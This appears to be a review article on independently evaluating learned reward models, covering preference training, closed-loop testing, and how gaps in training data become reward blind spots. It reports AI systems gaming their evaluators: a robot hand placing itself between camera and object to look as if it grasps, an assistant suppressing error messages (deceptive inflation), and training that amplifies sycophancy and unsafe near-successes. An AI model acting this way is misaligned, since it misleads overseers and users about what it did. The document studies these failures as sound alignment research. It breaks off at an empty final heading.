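# Independent closed-loop evaluation of learned reward models and the blind spots they inherit from training data

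## What a learned reward model is and what it means to evaluate one independently

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores the behaviour of an AI system, called the policy. The policy may be a language model, a robot controller or a driving system. Developers train the reward model on human judgements, or on recordings of a task done well, and then use its scores to train the policy. Reward models are useful for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer, changing lanes naturally or folding a napkin without tearing it.

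A reward model's scores can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. In *Position* (2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy describe a robot told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, but the scores from all three reward models they applied to the video kept rising, even during the collision. A developer who saw only the scores would have considered the attempt good and trained the robot to repeat it. Independent evaluation means trying to catch such errors with labels, data and measurements that were not used to train the reward model or the policy.

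### Learning to score from comparisons and from recordings

For language models the usual training material is preference data, i.e., pairs of behaviours with a label for the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the standard procedure. A model produces two replies, A and B, to the same prompt x, and a person or an AI judge marks the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links these labels to scores. In words, the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. In symbols, with r for the score:

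P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. A pair scored three points apart has a loss of 0.05 if the order is right and 3.05 if it is wrong.

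The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the result unchanged. A high score therefore means that a reply is better than the alternatives, not that it is acceptable. The labels also don't record how much better one reply is than another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) illustrates this with two types of action. Evaluators always value type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit scores it about 0.4 points higher than B, even though B's average value is four times as large.

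Demonstration data are recordings of a task, usually done by skilled people and usually with success. They contain no comparisons, but inverse reinforcement learning can use them to infer a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists four difficulties: the recordings generally do not determine a single reward, good recordings must be obtainable, the resulting policy struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. The first matters most here. If a recording shows a driver stopping at a red light behind another car, a reward for obeying the signal fits it as well as a reward for copying the car in front.

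Robotics researchers often use a simpler method and train the network to predict progress. In ReWind, one of the three reward models in the lid-and-bowl case, the target for frame t of a successful recording with T frames is t/T, so frame 30 of 120 has the target 0.25 and the last frame has the target 1. ReWind is also trained on artificial failures, which are successful recordings that have been shuffled or perturbed, and every frame in them has the target 0. None of these targets depends on whether a lid touched a bowl.

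### Training, selecting and grading

The main use of a reward model is reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces behaviour, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. Lambert gives the usual objective, here with π for the policy under training and π₀ for the policy before training:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs y. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Casper and colleagues note that, without it, language models in early experiments often ended up producing nonsensical text.

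The objective has an exact solution, which *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses to analyse robot training. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If β = 0.5 and two outputs start out equally likely, a one-point difference in score makes the higher-scoring output about seven times as likely as the other. The result is the same whether or not that output deserved the extra point. The penalty doesn't single out bad behaviour either, because it depends only on distance from the starting policy.

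Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates N outputs, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A robot can choose among candidate actions this way, and a car among planned paths. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every candidate is poor, the reward model can only choose among poor ones. Even when good candidates are available, the system will choose a bad one if the reward model wrongly gives it the highest score.

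The third use is automatic grading, where a reward model replaces human evaluators in judging how good a policy is. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics perform the same task, although the two research fields rarely cite each other. Many developers also give a general language model written instructions and ask it to compare two replies, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. According to Lambert, they use such judges both for evaluation and for creating preference data. If the same judge supplies both the training labels and the final grade, a good grade is weak evidence of good behaviour.

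### Blind spots and held-out accuracy

A blind spot is a class of behaviour that people would reject and that the reward model fails to penalise. For example, the three robot reward models failed to penalise contact between the lid and the bowl. The standard check on a reward model is its held-out accuracy, which is how often it picks the preferred behaviour in labelled pairs that the developers kept out of training. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench measure accuracy in the same way on a fixed collection of pairs.

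A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues cite rates of agreement between people of 63% to 77% in three well-known language-model projects, so an accuracy far below 100% need not indicate a fault. High accuracy can also hide faults. If 5 of 1,000 held-out pairs test for a particular kind of bad behaviour and the reward model gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. If the behaviour is absent from the collected data, a random split leaves it out of both the training and held-out sets, so accuracy is unaffected. Luo and colleagues describe robot training in which the reward model separated successes from failures well and the success rate rose, but the robot also became more likely to act on the wrong object.

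### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Held-out pairs are fixed before the test begins, but the actions of a policy in use shape the situations it meets next. Open-loop evaluation scores single outputs or plans on recorded situations that the policy did not bring about. In closed-loop evaluation, the evaluator lets the policy's actions change what comes next and measures the resulting behaviour.

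Driving research has the clearest examples of open-loop and closed-loop tests. A common open-loop test uses nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measures how far a system's planned path is from the path the human driver took. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, the system drives 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react to it. The score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Small errors can build up in a closed-loop test, so a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane may eventually leave the road. In an open-loop test, the same drift has no effect on the rest of the recording. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that matching a recording cannot measure whether a system recovers from its own mistakes.

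*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for seven driving systems. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, 0.73, but the second-lowest closed-loop driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, and the best driving score, 65.89. Across all seven systems, the rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36. The negative sign is expected, but chance could easily produce a correlation of this size in so small a sample.

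Better open-loop tests exist. NAVSIM checks a planned path for collisions, road limits and progress instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. For eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. It still misplaced some systems, including SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to SafeDrive's caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as driving too slowly.

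The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop tests is easier to miss with language models, because standard training with a reward model is a single step. The prompt comes from a dataset, the policy replies, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. Replies don't affect later prompts in an open-loop language test either, such as a benchmark whose user messages are all written in advance. *FIGS* (2026) is a closed-loop test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A second language model plays the user and responds to each of the assistant's messages, and a judge scores the conversation.

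Fixed test conversations can miss many failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that test methods that learned from the target model's replies produced the unwanted behaviour in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks. The fixed test cases of existing benchmarks found few or no failures on those tasks. Because the learned methods search for failures, the percentages do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

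The simulated user is a weakness of closed-loop language tests. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that when real people talked with a model, sycophancy by either one predicted more sycophancy in the other's next turn. With simulated users, the model instead became less sycophantic after the user became more so. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users tend to lack the frictions of real conversations, which could make such tests too optimistic. The size of the problem seems to depend on the measure. In *FIGS*, sycophancy rates hardly changed when a different model played the user, but on the benchmark's other failure measure, the rate for DeepSeek as the assistant rose from 17% to 42% with a stronger simulator.

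### The kinds of independence

Once the policy acts, someone or something still has to judge the result. The question of independent evaluation largely starts from an argument that Casper and colleagues made in 2023. Developers learn a reward model because they do not have the true reward, so they cannot compare the two directly. Instead they train a policy on the reward model and ask people to judge what the policy produces. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, and Casper and colleagues concluded that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. If people overlook an error when they label pairs, they will probably overlook it again when they grade the policy. Casper and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

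Suppose training lets through 10% of bad behaviours. If an unrelated test misses 10% of those, 1% of all bad behaviours escape both, but if the test has exactly the same weaknesses as the training, the full 10% escape. Casper and colleagues made an argument about the standard procedure and did not measure where real systems lie between these two cases. They classed the problem as one that better methods could address.

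An evaluation can differ from training in several respects, or in only one. The most obvious is the labels. Tian and colleagues compared reward models with human judgments from RoboArena, a multi-site robot benchmark where evaluators score each attempt from 0 to 100 and explain in writing why one attempt is better than another. These evaluators could take an unstable grasp or an unsafe contact into account, whereas ReWind's training targets came from the position of a frame in a recording. The separation is less complete in *FIGS*, because a GLM model graded all the conversations, including those of the GLM assistant.

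Relabelling the same data achieves little, because a labeller cannot penalise a collision that is not in the recordings. RoboArena also differs from ReWind in its data, which show policies succeeding and failing on real robots, whereas ReWind learned from expert demonstrations. Closed-loop evaluation produces different data because it records how a policy behaves after being trained against the reward model.

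Even new labels on new data can share a fault with the original labels if both groups of labelers rely on the same camera view. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from 2017 in which people watched a screen and judged whether a robot hand was holding an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A second group of judges with the same view would very likely have approved as well. A different source of measurement, such as a contact sensor or a second camera, would have exposed the trick.

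Luo and colleagues use a channel of this kind. Their reward models receive camera images, but the researchers use the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts to check whether the robot opened the right drawer. As a control, they also train the same starting policy on a ground-truth reward computed from that record. If the unwanted behaviour grows under the learned reward but not under the control, the reward model is at fault, not the training method. The channel must still record the relevant quantity. If the simulator log had contained only the final position of the lid, the robot that hit the bowl would have passed.

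Finally, someone other than the developer can run the evaluation. In RoboArena, the evaluator chooses the task and doesn't know which policies are running. This makes it harder for developers to pick flattering tasks or leave out bad results. It does not remove blind spots by itself, because an outside evaluator who grades with the developer's reward model, or with a judge trained on the same preference data, is likely to repeat the reward model's errors.

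## Theory of how gaps in training data become gaps in the reward

A reward model can fit every label in its training data and still have a blind spot, because the labels may leave part of the reward undetermined. This happens when no comparison provides information about the bad behaviour, when the bad behaviour always appears alongside something people like, or when the labeller or the reward model cannot detect the harm. Each case has a short mathematical explanation, and one can then use the training objective to calculate which errors the policy will learn to exploit.

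### Behaviour missing from the data

The simplest reward model adds up features of a behaviour, each multiplied by a weight. A feature might be how much of a task a robot completed, or whether it hit something. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that fitting such a model to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. Comparisons can therefore identify only the weights that affect differences in reward. The gradient shows why. Let w be the weights and Δ the features of the chosen behaviour minus those of the rejected one. For a single pair,

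loss = −log σ(w · Δ)

slope of the loss in weight k = −(1 − σ(w · Δ)) × Δₖ

If Δₖ is zero in every pair, the slope is zero in every pair and training never moves weight k.

Suppose the reward is 2 × progress + w × collision, where collision is 1 if the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and w starts at 0. No training pair contains a collision, so w stays at 0. A clean run with progress 0.8 then scores 1.6, while a colliding run with progress 1.0 scores 2.0. The model therefore assigns a probability of σ(0.4), or about 0.60, to the colliding run being preferred. A million more collision-free pairs would give a more precise estimate of the weight on progress but leave w at 0. Pairs in which both runs collide would also leave w at 0, because the collision terms cancel.

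If a labeller compares just one relevant pair and prefers the clean run to the colliding one, a gradient step of size 1 changes w to −0.60 and the weight on progress to 1.88. The clean run then scores 1.50 and the colliding run 1.28.

Real reward models have no separate weight for collisions. Their features are numbers that a pretrained network computes (4,096 per input for the language model LLaMA 7B), and developers usually train this network along with the final weights. The score of an unseen collision therefore depends on which familiar behaviours it resembles. The score might be low if, for instance, the collision looks like the abrupt stops that labellers disliked. The argument shows only that the comparisons do not determine the score, not that the score is always too high.

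Behaviour that is rare in the training data is nearly as much of a problem as behaviour that is missing from it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) notes that data can give every behaviour some probability and still have poor statistical coverage. If only 10 of 100,000 pairs differ in whether a collision occurs, the estimate of w depends on ten labels. Other things being equal, its standard error is about 100 times what it would be if every pair differed. The problem is worse for a reward model that has learned only from successful recordings, since it has no real examples of failure.

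### Features that always appear together

A comparison records which behaviour someone preferred, but not why. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents that train on it can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

The same confusion can arise when a reward model learns from comparisons. Let the reward be a × coin + b × right, and suppose the preferred run always gets the coin and ends on the right, while the rejected run does neither. The loss then depends only on a + b, so the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the comparisons equally well. If the coin is moved to the left, the first reward favours going left and the second favours going right. Gradient descent starting from zero would make a and b equal, because the loss has the same gradient with respect to each.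 A run that fetches the coin on the left would then tie with a run that goes right and misses it. If the "right" feature were encoded as 2 instead of 1, it would get twice the coin's weight and have four times its influence on the score. Which run the reward favours therefore depends on how the network encodes its input, which is unrelated to what the labellers wanted.

When a harm always accompanies something people like, the problem is algebraically the same as when the harm is missing from the data, since in both cases there is a direction in which the training pairs never vary. The practical result can be worse, because the reward model can give the harm a positive score, while a missing harm typically just goes unpenalised. If every fast delivery in the data also passed close to pedestrians, and labellers preferred fast deliveries, the reward model may come to favour passing close to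 pedestrians.

The systematic study *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy labels and partial views of the situation can each make it harder to recover the right reward. Policies optimised for a wrongly identified reward generally moved away from the reward model's training data, towards behaviour with a high learned reward and a low true one.

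*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats the problem as causal inference, which usually requires overlap, meaning that the factors that might explain a preference occur in different combinations. If all the confident replies in a dataset are correct and all the hesitant ones are wrong, no statistical method can determine from the labels alone whether people value confidence or correctness. Someone has to add replies that are confident and wrong. The paper therefore recommends that developers vary such factors deliberately instead of gathering comparisons passively, but acknowledges that controlling overlap is difficult in practice. Developers also have to identify a factor before they can vary it, which is hardest for blind spots that nobody suspects.

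### Harm that nobody observes

Adding examples of a bad behaviour to the data does not help if the labeller cannot see what is wrong with it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. Apart from this, the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, which Lang and colleagues regard as an optimistic assumption about people. With unlimited comparisons, standard training then recovers how good each behaviour looks to the evaluator, not how good it is.

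Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. When the log has no message about a package, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. As an illustration with invented values, if skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −2 and a failure with a hidden error −3, then an evaluator who believes with probability p that an empty log conceals a failure will value that log at −3p. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it whenever p is below two thirds, although it is always worse. In their small simulations of this example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their own version of this calculation predicted.

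They also prove a general result, which follows from simple bookkeeping. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best differ in both apparent and true value, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so it must involve either more overestimation or less underestimation than the other. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In overjustification, the policy gives up some true value to make its good work visible, for example by filling the log with detail that the user doesn't want. The theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

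Lang and colleagues show that modelling the evaluator's limited view can sometimes correct for it, but that some ambiguity can survive even if the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and has unlimited data. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the values of the two cases, so a reward that gives an arbitrarily high score to the version with suppressed messages can fit the feedback perfectly. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the truly optimal policy in three of four small test cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

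A reward model's input can also leave out relevant events. Robometer, one of the robot reward models that Luo and colleagues test, receives eight frames from each execution. If a brief contact falls between frames and leaves no visible trace, executions with and without the contact produce identical inputs, so the model must give them the same score no matter how many labels it is trained on.

### What training does with a wrong score

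A wrong score does harm only if training makes the behaviour more common. Luo and colleagues take the exact solution under a KL penalty, with its multiplier of e^(r/β) for each output, and sum it over classes of outcome, such as successes and failures. If an outcome c starts with share p₀(c), its share after training is

p(c) = p₀(c) × M(c) / M

where M(c) is the average of e^(r/β) within that outcome and M is its average over everything the starting policy does. When training is light, 1/β is small and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The ratio M(c)/M is then roughly 1 + (mean reward of c − overall mean reward)/β. An outcome therefore grows under light training exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. It does not have to outscore success.

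If a robot's attempts are initially 20% successes (reward 0.65), 15% unsafe near-successes (reward 0.60) and 65% plain failures (reward 0.20), the mean reward is 0.35. Successes and unsafe near-successes both earn more than the mean, so training should make both more common.

| Strength of training, 1/β | Success | Unsafe near-success | Plain failure | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0.35 |
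| 3 | 40% | 26% | 34% | 0.48 |
| 7 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 86% | 14% | under 0.1% | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks all three outcomes in the right order, and the success rate doubles by 1/β = 3. Unsafe behaviour still rises by 11 percentage points, because it replaces plain failures, which score much lower. It keeps rising until the mean score over all outcomes reaches 0.60, the score for unsafe behaviour, shortly after 1/β = 7. After that, it falls as success replaces it.

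If the unsafe outcome scored 0.70 instead, slightly above success, the early stages would look similar. Success would rise to 44% at 1/β = 10, then fall to 23% at 1/β = 30, with unsafe behaviour at 77%. This is overoptimisation in the usual sense. The developer could detect the problem from the falling success rate in this case, but not in the first.

The average of e^(r/β) gives great weight to high scores, so a few extreme ones can reverse the direction of change as training gets stronger. Suppose 90% of unsafe attempts score 0.2, the other 10% score 2.0, and everything else scores 0.5. The unsafe mean is 0.38, below 0.5, so very light training makes unsafe attempts rarer. At 1/β = 3, however, their average multiplier is 42, against 4.5 for the rest, so they become more common. Luo and colleagues add that the comparison should be between outcomes the policy can actually trade against one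 another. If a robot's only real choice is which of two cubes to stack, the condition depends on whether stacking the wrong cube scores higher than stacking the right one. They test the condition in training runs on both kinds of task.

Real algorithms also may not reach the exact solution. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study REINFORCE, the basic method from which the common algorithms PPO and GRPO derive. They construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet training makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. The model eventually recovers, but this can take exponentially many steps.

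The gradient formula suggests how common behaviour can crowd out better behaviour. REINFORCE changes the weight on an output in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. In the robot example, if successes start at 5% and unsafe near-successes at 30%, and each outcome is treated as a single output, the first step raises the weight on the unsafe outcome five times as much as the weight on success. The exact solution, by contrast, always favours success. Huang and colleagues prove the effect for a specially constructed case, though they expect it to persist in practice. Because it occurs even with a perfectly correct reward, growth in an inferior outcome does not by itself prove that the reward model is faulty.

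### The growth condition applied to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the condition to language models whose users state a false belief. A reply can either agree with the user or correct the mistake. If p is the share of agreeing replies before training, the exact change in that share is

p(1 − p) × (M(agree) − M(correct)) / M

Under light training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher mean reward than other replies. The size of the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of replies that agree. This factor is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time, so training has little effect on a model that almost always or almost never agrees. Under this formula, training can only amplify behaviour that the starting policy sometimes produces.

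Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the labels. Only mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees and the other corrects, can show how people value agreement against correction. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the mean log-odds across these pairs that labellers prefer the agreeing reply is positive.

The reward can lean towards correction even when most comparisons favour agreement. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the mean log-odds are about −0.1, and the reward leans towards correction. A few pairs with a strong preference can outweigh many with a mild one, so it is worthwhile to collect clear-cut cases of harmful agreement.

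To test how often real reward models favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer and generated 128 replies to each. They instructed a model to agree with the user in half of the replies and correct the user in the other half, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Replies written to instruction may differ from what a model would say unprompted, so this figure is better evidence about the reward models than about any particular policy.

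A second test used best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. Best-of-N can differ from training, though. In the robot example, the unsafe share would rise from 15% to 24% at N = 3 but fall to 3% at N = 16, because the candidates would nearly always include at least one success.

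Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing, which is to subtract β × log(M(agree)/M(correct)) from the score of each agreeing reply whenever that quantity is positive. The same formula works for the robot. At 1/β = 3, subtracting 0.23 from the unsafe score holds unsafe behaviour at 15%, and success rises to 46% instead of 40%. The correction requires a detector for the unwanted behaviour, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as it does the reward model's. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation in their analysis, and they did not test the correction in training.

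### What coverage guarantees

Optimising the policy changes which behaviour the reward model has to score, and so where it must extrapolate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the resulting error as decision-dependent. Several proofs limit how much can go wrong, provided the data cover the behaviour in question.

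Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward:

gap ≤ C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution)

The coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from the training distribution. It is calculated by dividing each behaviour's probability under the policy by its probability under the training distribution, squaring these ratios, averaging the squares over the training distribution and taking the square root.

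Suppose unsafe behaviour makes up 1% of the training distribution and 30% of what the trained policy does, with the other behaviours keeping their relative proportions. C is then about 3.1. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 0.31. A reward model that gives unsafe behaviour 1 instead of 0 and is right about everything else nearly reaches this bound, because its root-mean-square error is exactly 0.1 and it overstates this policy's average score by 0.30. If unsafe behaviour made up only 0.01% of the training distribution, C would be 30 and the bound would exceed the whole scale. If it were absent, the ratio would be undefined and the theorem would not apply.

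The guarantee is therefore most useful when the comparisons come from the policy that is about to be trained, because the KL penalty then limits C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mix of prompts stays the same, the exact solution cannot multiply any probability by more than e^(1/β). At 1/β = 3, that factor is about 20 and C is at most 4.5. No such limit applies when a reward model learns from expert recordings and then scores a clumsy robot, because the robot fails in ways that never occur in the recordings. The bound is also hard to apply in practice because its error term is measured against the true reward, which, as Tang and colleagues note, pairwise labels do not normally reveal.

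Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a more optimistic bound on how far the policy falls short of the best achievable performance. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so quadrupling the prompts halves the bound. This rate does not depend on the number of features. The result mainly requires the features that vary among the policy's possible responses to the training prompts to nearly span the features of every other prompt and response, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. A type of harm that none of the training prompts could bring out would violate this condition.

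Li and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and is available during training. Their proof shows that a policy can generalise from limited prompts when the reward is right, but it does not cover cases where a learned reward is wrong. They warn that using the guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified model could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

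### When everyone agrees on what is unsafe

Comparisons usually come from many people who want different things. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) ask whether a single reward model can still learn a safety rule they all share. In their model, each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a penalty of −K for every unsafe step. If a run has L steps and the personal reward per step is between −m and m, two runs can differ by at most 2Lm in personal reward. When K is larger than that, everyone prefers any safe run to any run with an unsafe step. For a run of 50 steps with m = 1, K must exceed 100.

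Lin and Brown prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from such a crowd also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. They use an earlier result that a Bradley-Terry fit to a mixed crowd ranks options by their Borda count, which is their average rate of winning against all the options. If everyone prefers run A to run B, then A beats everything that B beats, so A's count must be higher.

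This can fail through each of the three mechanisms. The theorem assumes comparisons among all runs, including unsafe ones, so it offers no guarantee when the data contains no unsafe behaviour. It effectively gives each run its own score, which rules out confounding, but a real network has to infer scores from features that runs share. It also requires every person to recognise the danger, and if a collision happens out of view, they may all make the same wrong judgement.

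Lin and Brown show that when groups disagree, the learned ranking matches one group's ranking completely once that group's share of the data passes a threshold. With 101 possible runs, the threshold lies between 50% and 99%, depending on how many other runs the group ranks between the disputed ones. A hazard that only a minority cares about could therefore disappear from the reward.

The theorem also concerns order, not size. A developer who adds the learned reward to the reward for a new task must choose how much weight to give the learned reward. In Lin and Brown's small language experiment, a weight of 0.25 let harmful responses through and a weight of 0.75 hurt performance on the task. Comparisons alone also cannot determine a minimum acceptable score, because they leave a constant unknown. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that this constant can differ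 from prompt to prompt.

Where its assumptions hold, though, the crowd theorem rules out the pattern in the robot example. In that example, unsafe near-successes became more common because they outscored plain failures, even though they ranked below successes. Lin and Brown's condition ranks every unsafe run below every safe one, including safe runs that achieve nothing. Under the exact solution, unsafe behaviour would then become less common at any strength of training. Whether real labellers meet the condition is an empirical question. They would have to prefer a robot that leaves the cup on the table to one that delivers it but knocks over a vase on the way, and the data would have to include that comparison.

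## Tests of language reward models on fixed examples

Theory can explain how gaps in training data cause blind spots in reward models, but it can't identify the blind spots of a particular model. The easiest way to look for them is to have the model score a fixed set of replies and then examine the scores. Researchers have used such sets to work out what reward models learn from their data and to predict how good a policy trained with those reward models will be.

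### What reward models memorise

A reward model may rank a pair correctly because it has learned something general, or only because that pair was in its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separate the two explanations by training the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair is in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For each pair they calculate

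counterfactual memorisation = P(correct order | pair in training) − P(correct order | pair not in training)

where each P is the Bradley-Terry probability, averaged over the relevant training runs. If a pair has a probability of 95% when it was in training and 40% when it was not, its memorisation is 0.55. A pair with 95% in both cases has a memorisation of zero, because the other pairs were enough to teach the reward model the answer. A pair with 10% in both cases also gets zero, so Verhoeven and colleagues analyse the two probabilities separately as well as the difference.

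They did this for two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated replies by 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who chose the best of four replies by a single model. For both datasets, the subsets leave out all of a person's pairs, so a reward model cannot learn that person's taste from their other choices.

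To find out which pairs need memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues described every reply by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refuses the request. They added what the datasets record about users and models, and trained a small network to predict each pair's probabilities from these features. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input, to see which features mattered. The features explained 33% to 63% of the variance, depending on the dataset and the quantity predicted.

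The reward models mostly memorised easy pairs. When someone had rated one reply far above the other, including the pair in training greatly raised the probability of the correct order, but a large rating gap helped little with unseen pairs. In PRISM, the rating gap contributed about three times as much to predictions for pairs in training as to those for unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues would prefer reward models to use general rules for the obvious cases and memory only for the subtle ones. They suspect the cause is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the reward model widens the score gap on a pair it already ranks correctly. The training formula for PRISM included the rating gap, which could also have contributed, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula had no such term.

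In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each reply. The reward models never received the names of the 21 language models but could recognise their styles, and their ranking of these models was close to people's. Favouring replies from usually strong models is useful on average, but it fails when a usually weak model writes the better reply. The reward models ranked such pairs much less accurately if they had not trained on them.

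In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The groups did differ in when they were recruited, as about nine in ten of the less educated people had joined in a second wave meant to bring in people like them. The reward models therefore seem to have memorised something about how the researchers assembled the dataset, although it isn't clear what.

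The simple cues of length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the reward models' predictions for unseen PRISM pairs as to those for pairs in training. The reward models favoured long replies and replies that did what the user asked, and they had to memorise the exceptions, which were refusals and short answers, some only one word long. This matters for safety because developers often want a reward model to score a refusal highly. However, when people preferred a reply that adopted the user's framing without question, a form of sycophancy, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs, which suggests that they had not learned a general preference for such replies.

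Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately overtrained small reward models with one billion parameters. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. It had fallen to 63% and 69% by the end of the third pass, when they measured memorisation, so they probably found more memorisation than they would have in a well-tuned reward model. A three-billion-parameter version gave similar results on PRISM. The analysis can show only associations, not causes, and a longer reply may differ from a shorter one in ways that the 84 features do not capture.

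The results weaken the case for splitting training and held-out data at random. If both halves contain replies by the same 21 models, a reward model that recognises their styles will do well on both. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire groups of users or all the replies by certain models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies whether training on narrowly bad examples makes reward models misjudge replies more widely. It similarly tests them on 799 pairs generated by a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that they cannot rely on the first generator's style. It also warns against generating both replies of a pair in one request, because the generator may then give the good and bad versions contrasting styles.

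### A reward model before and after safety training

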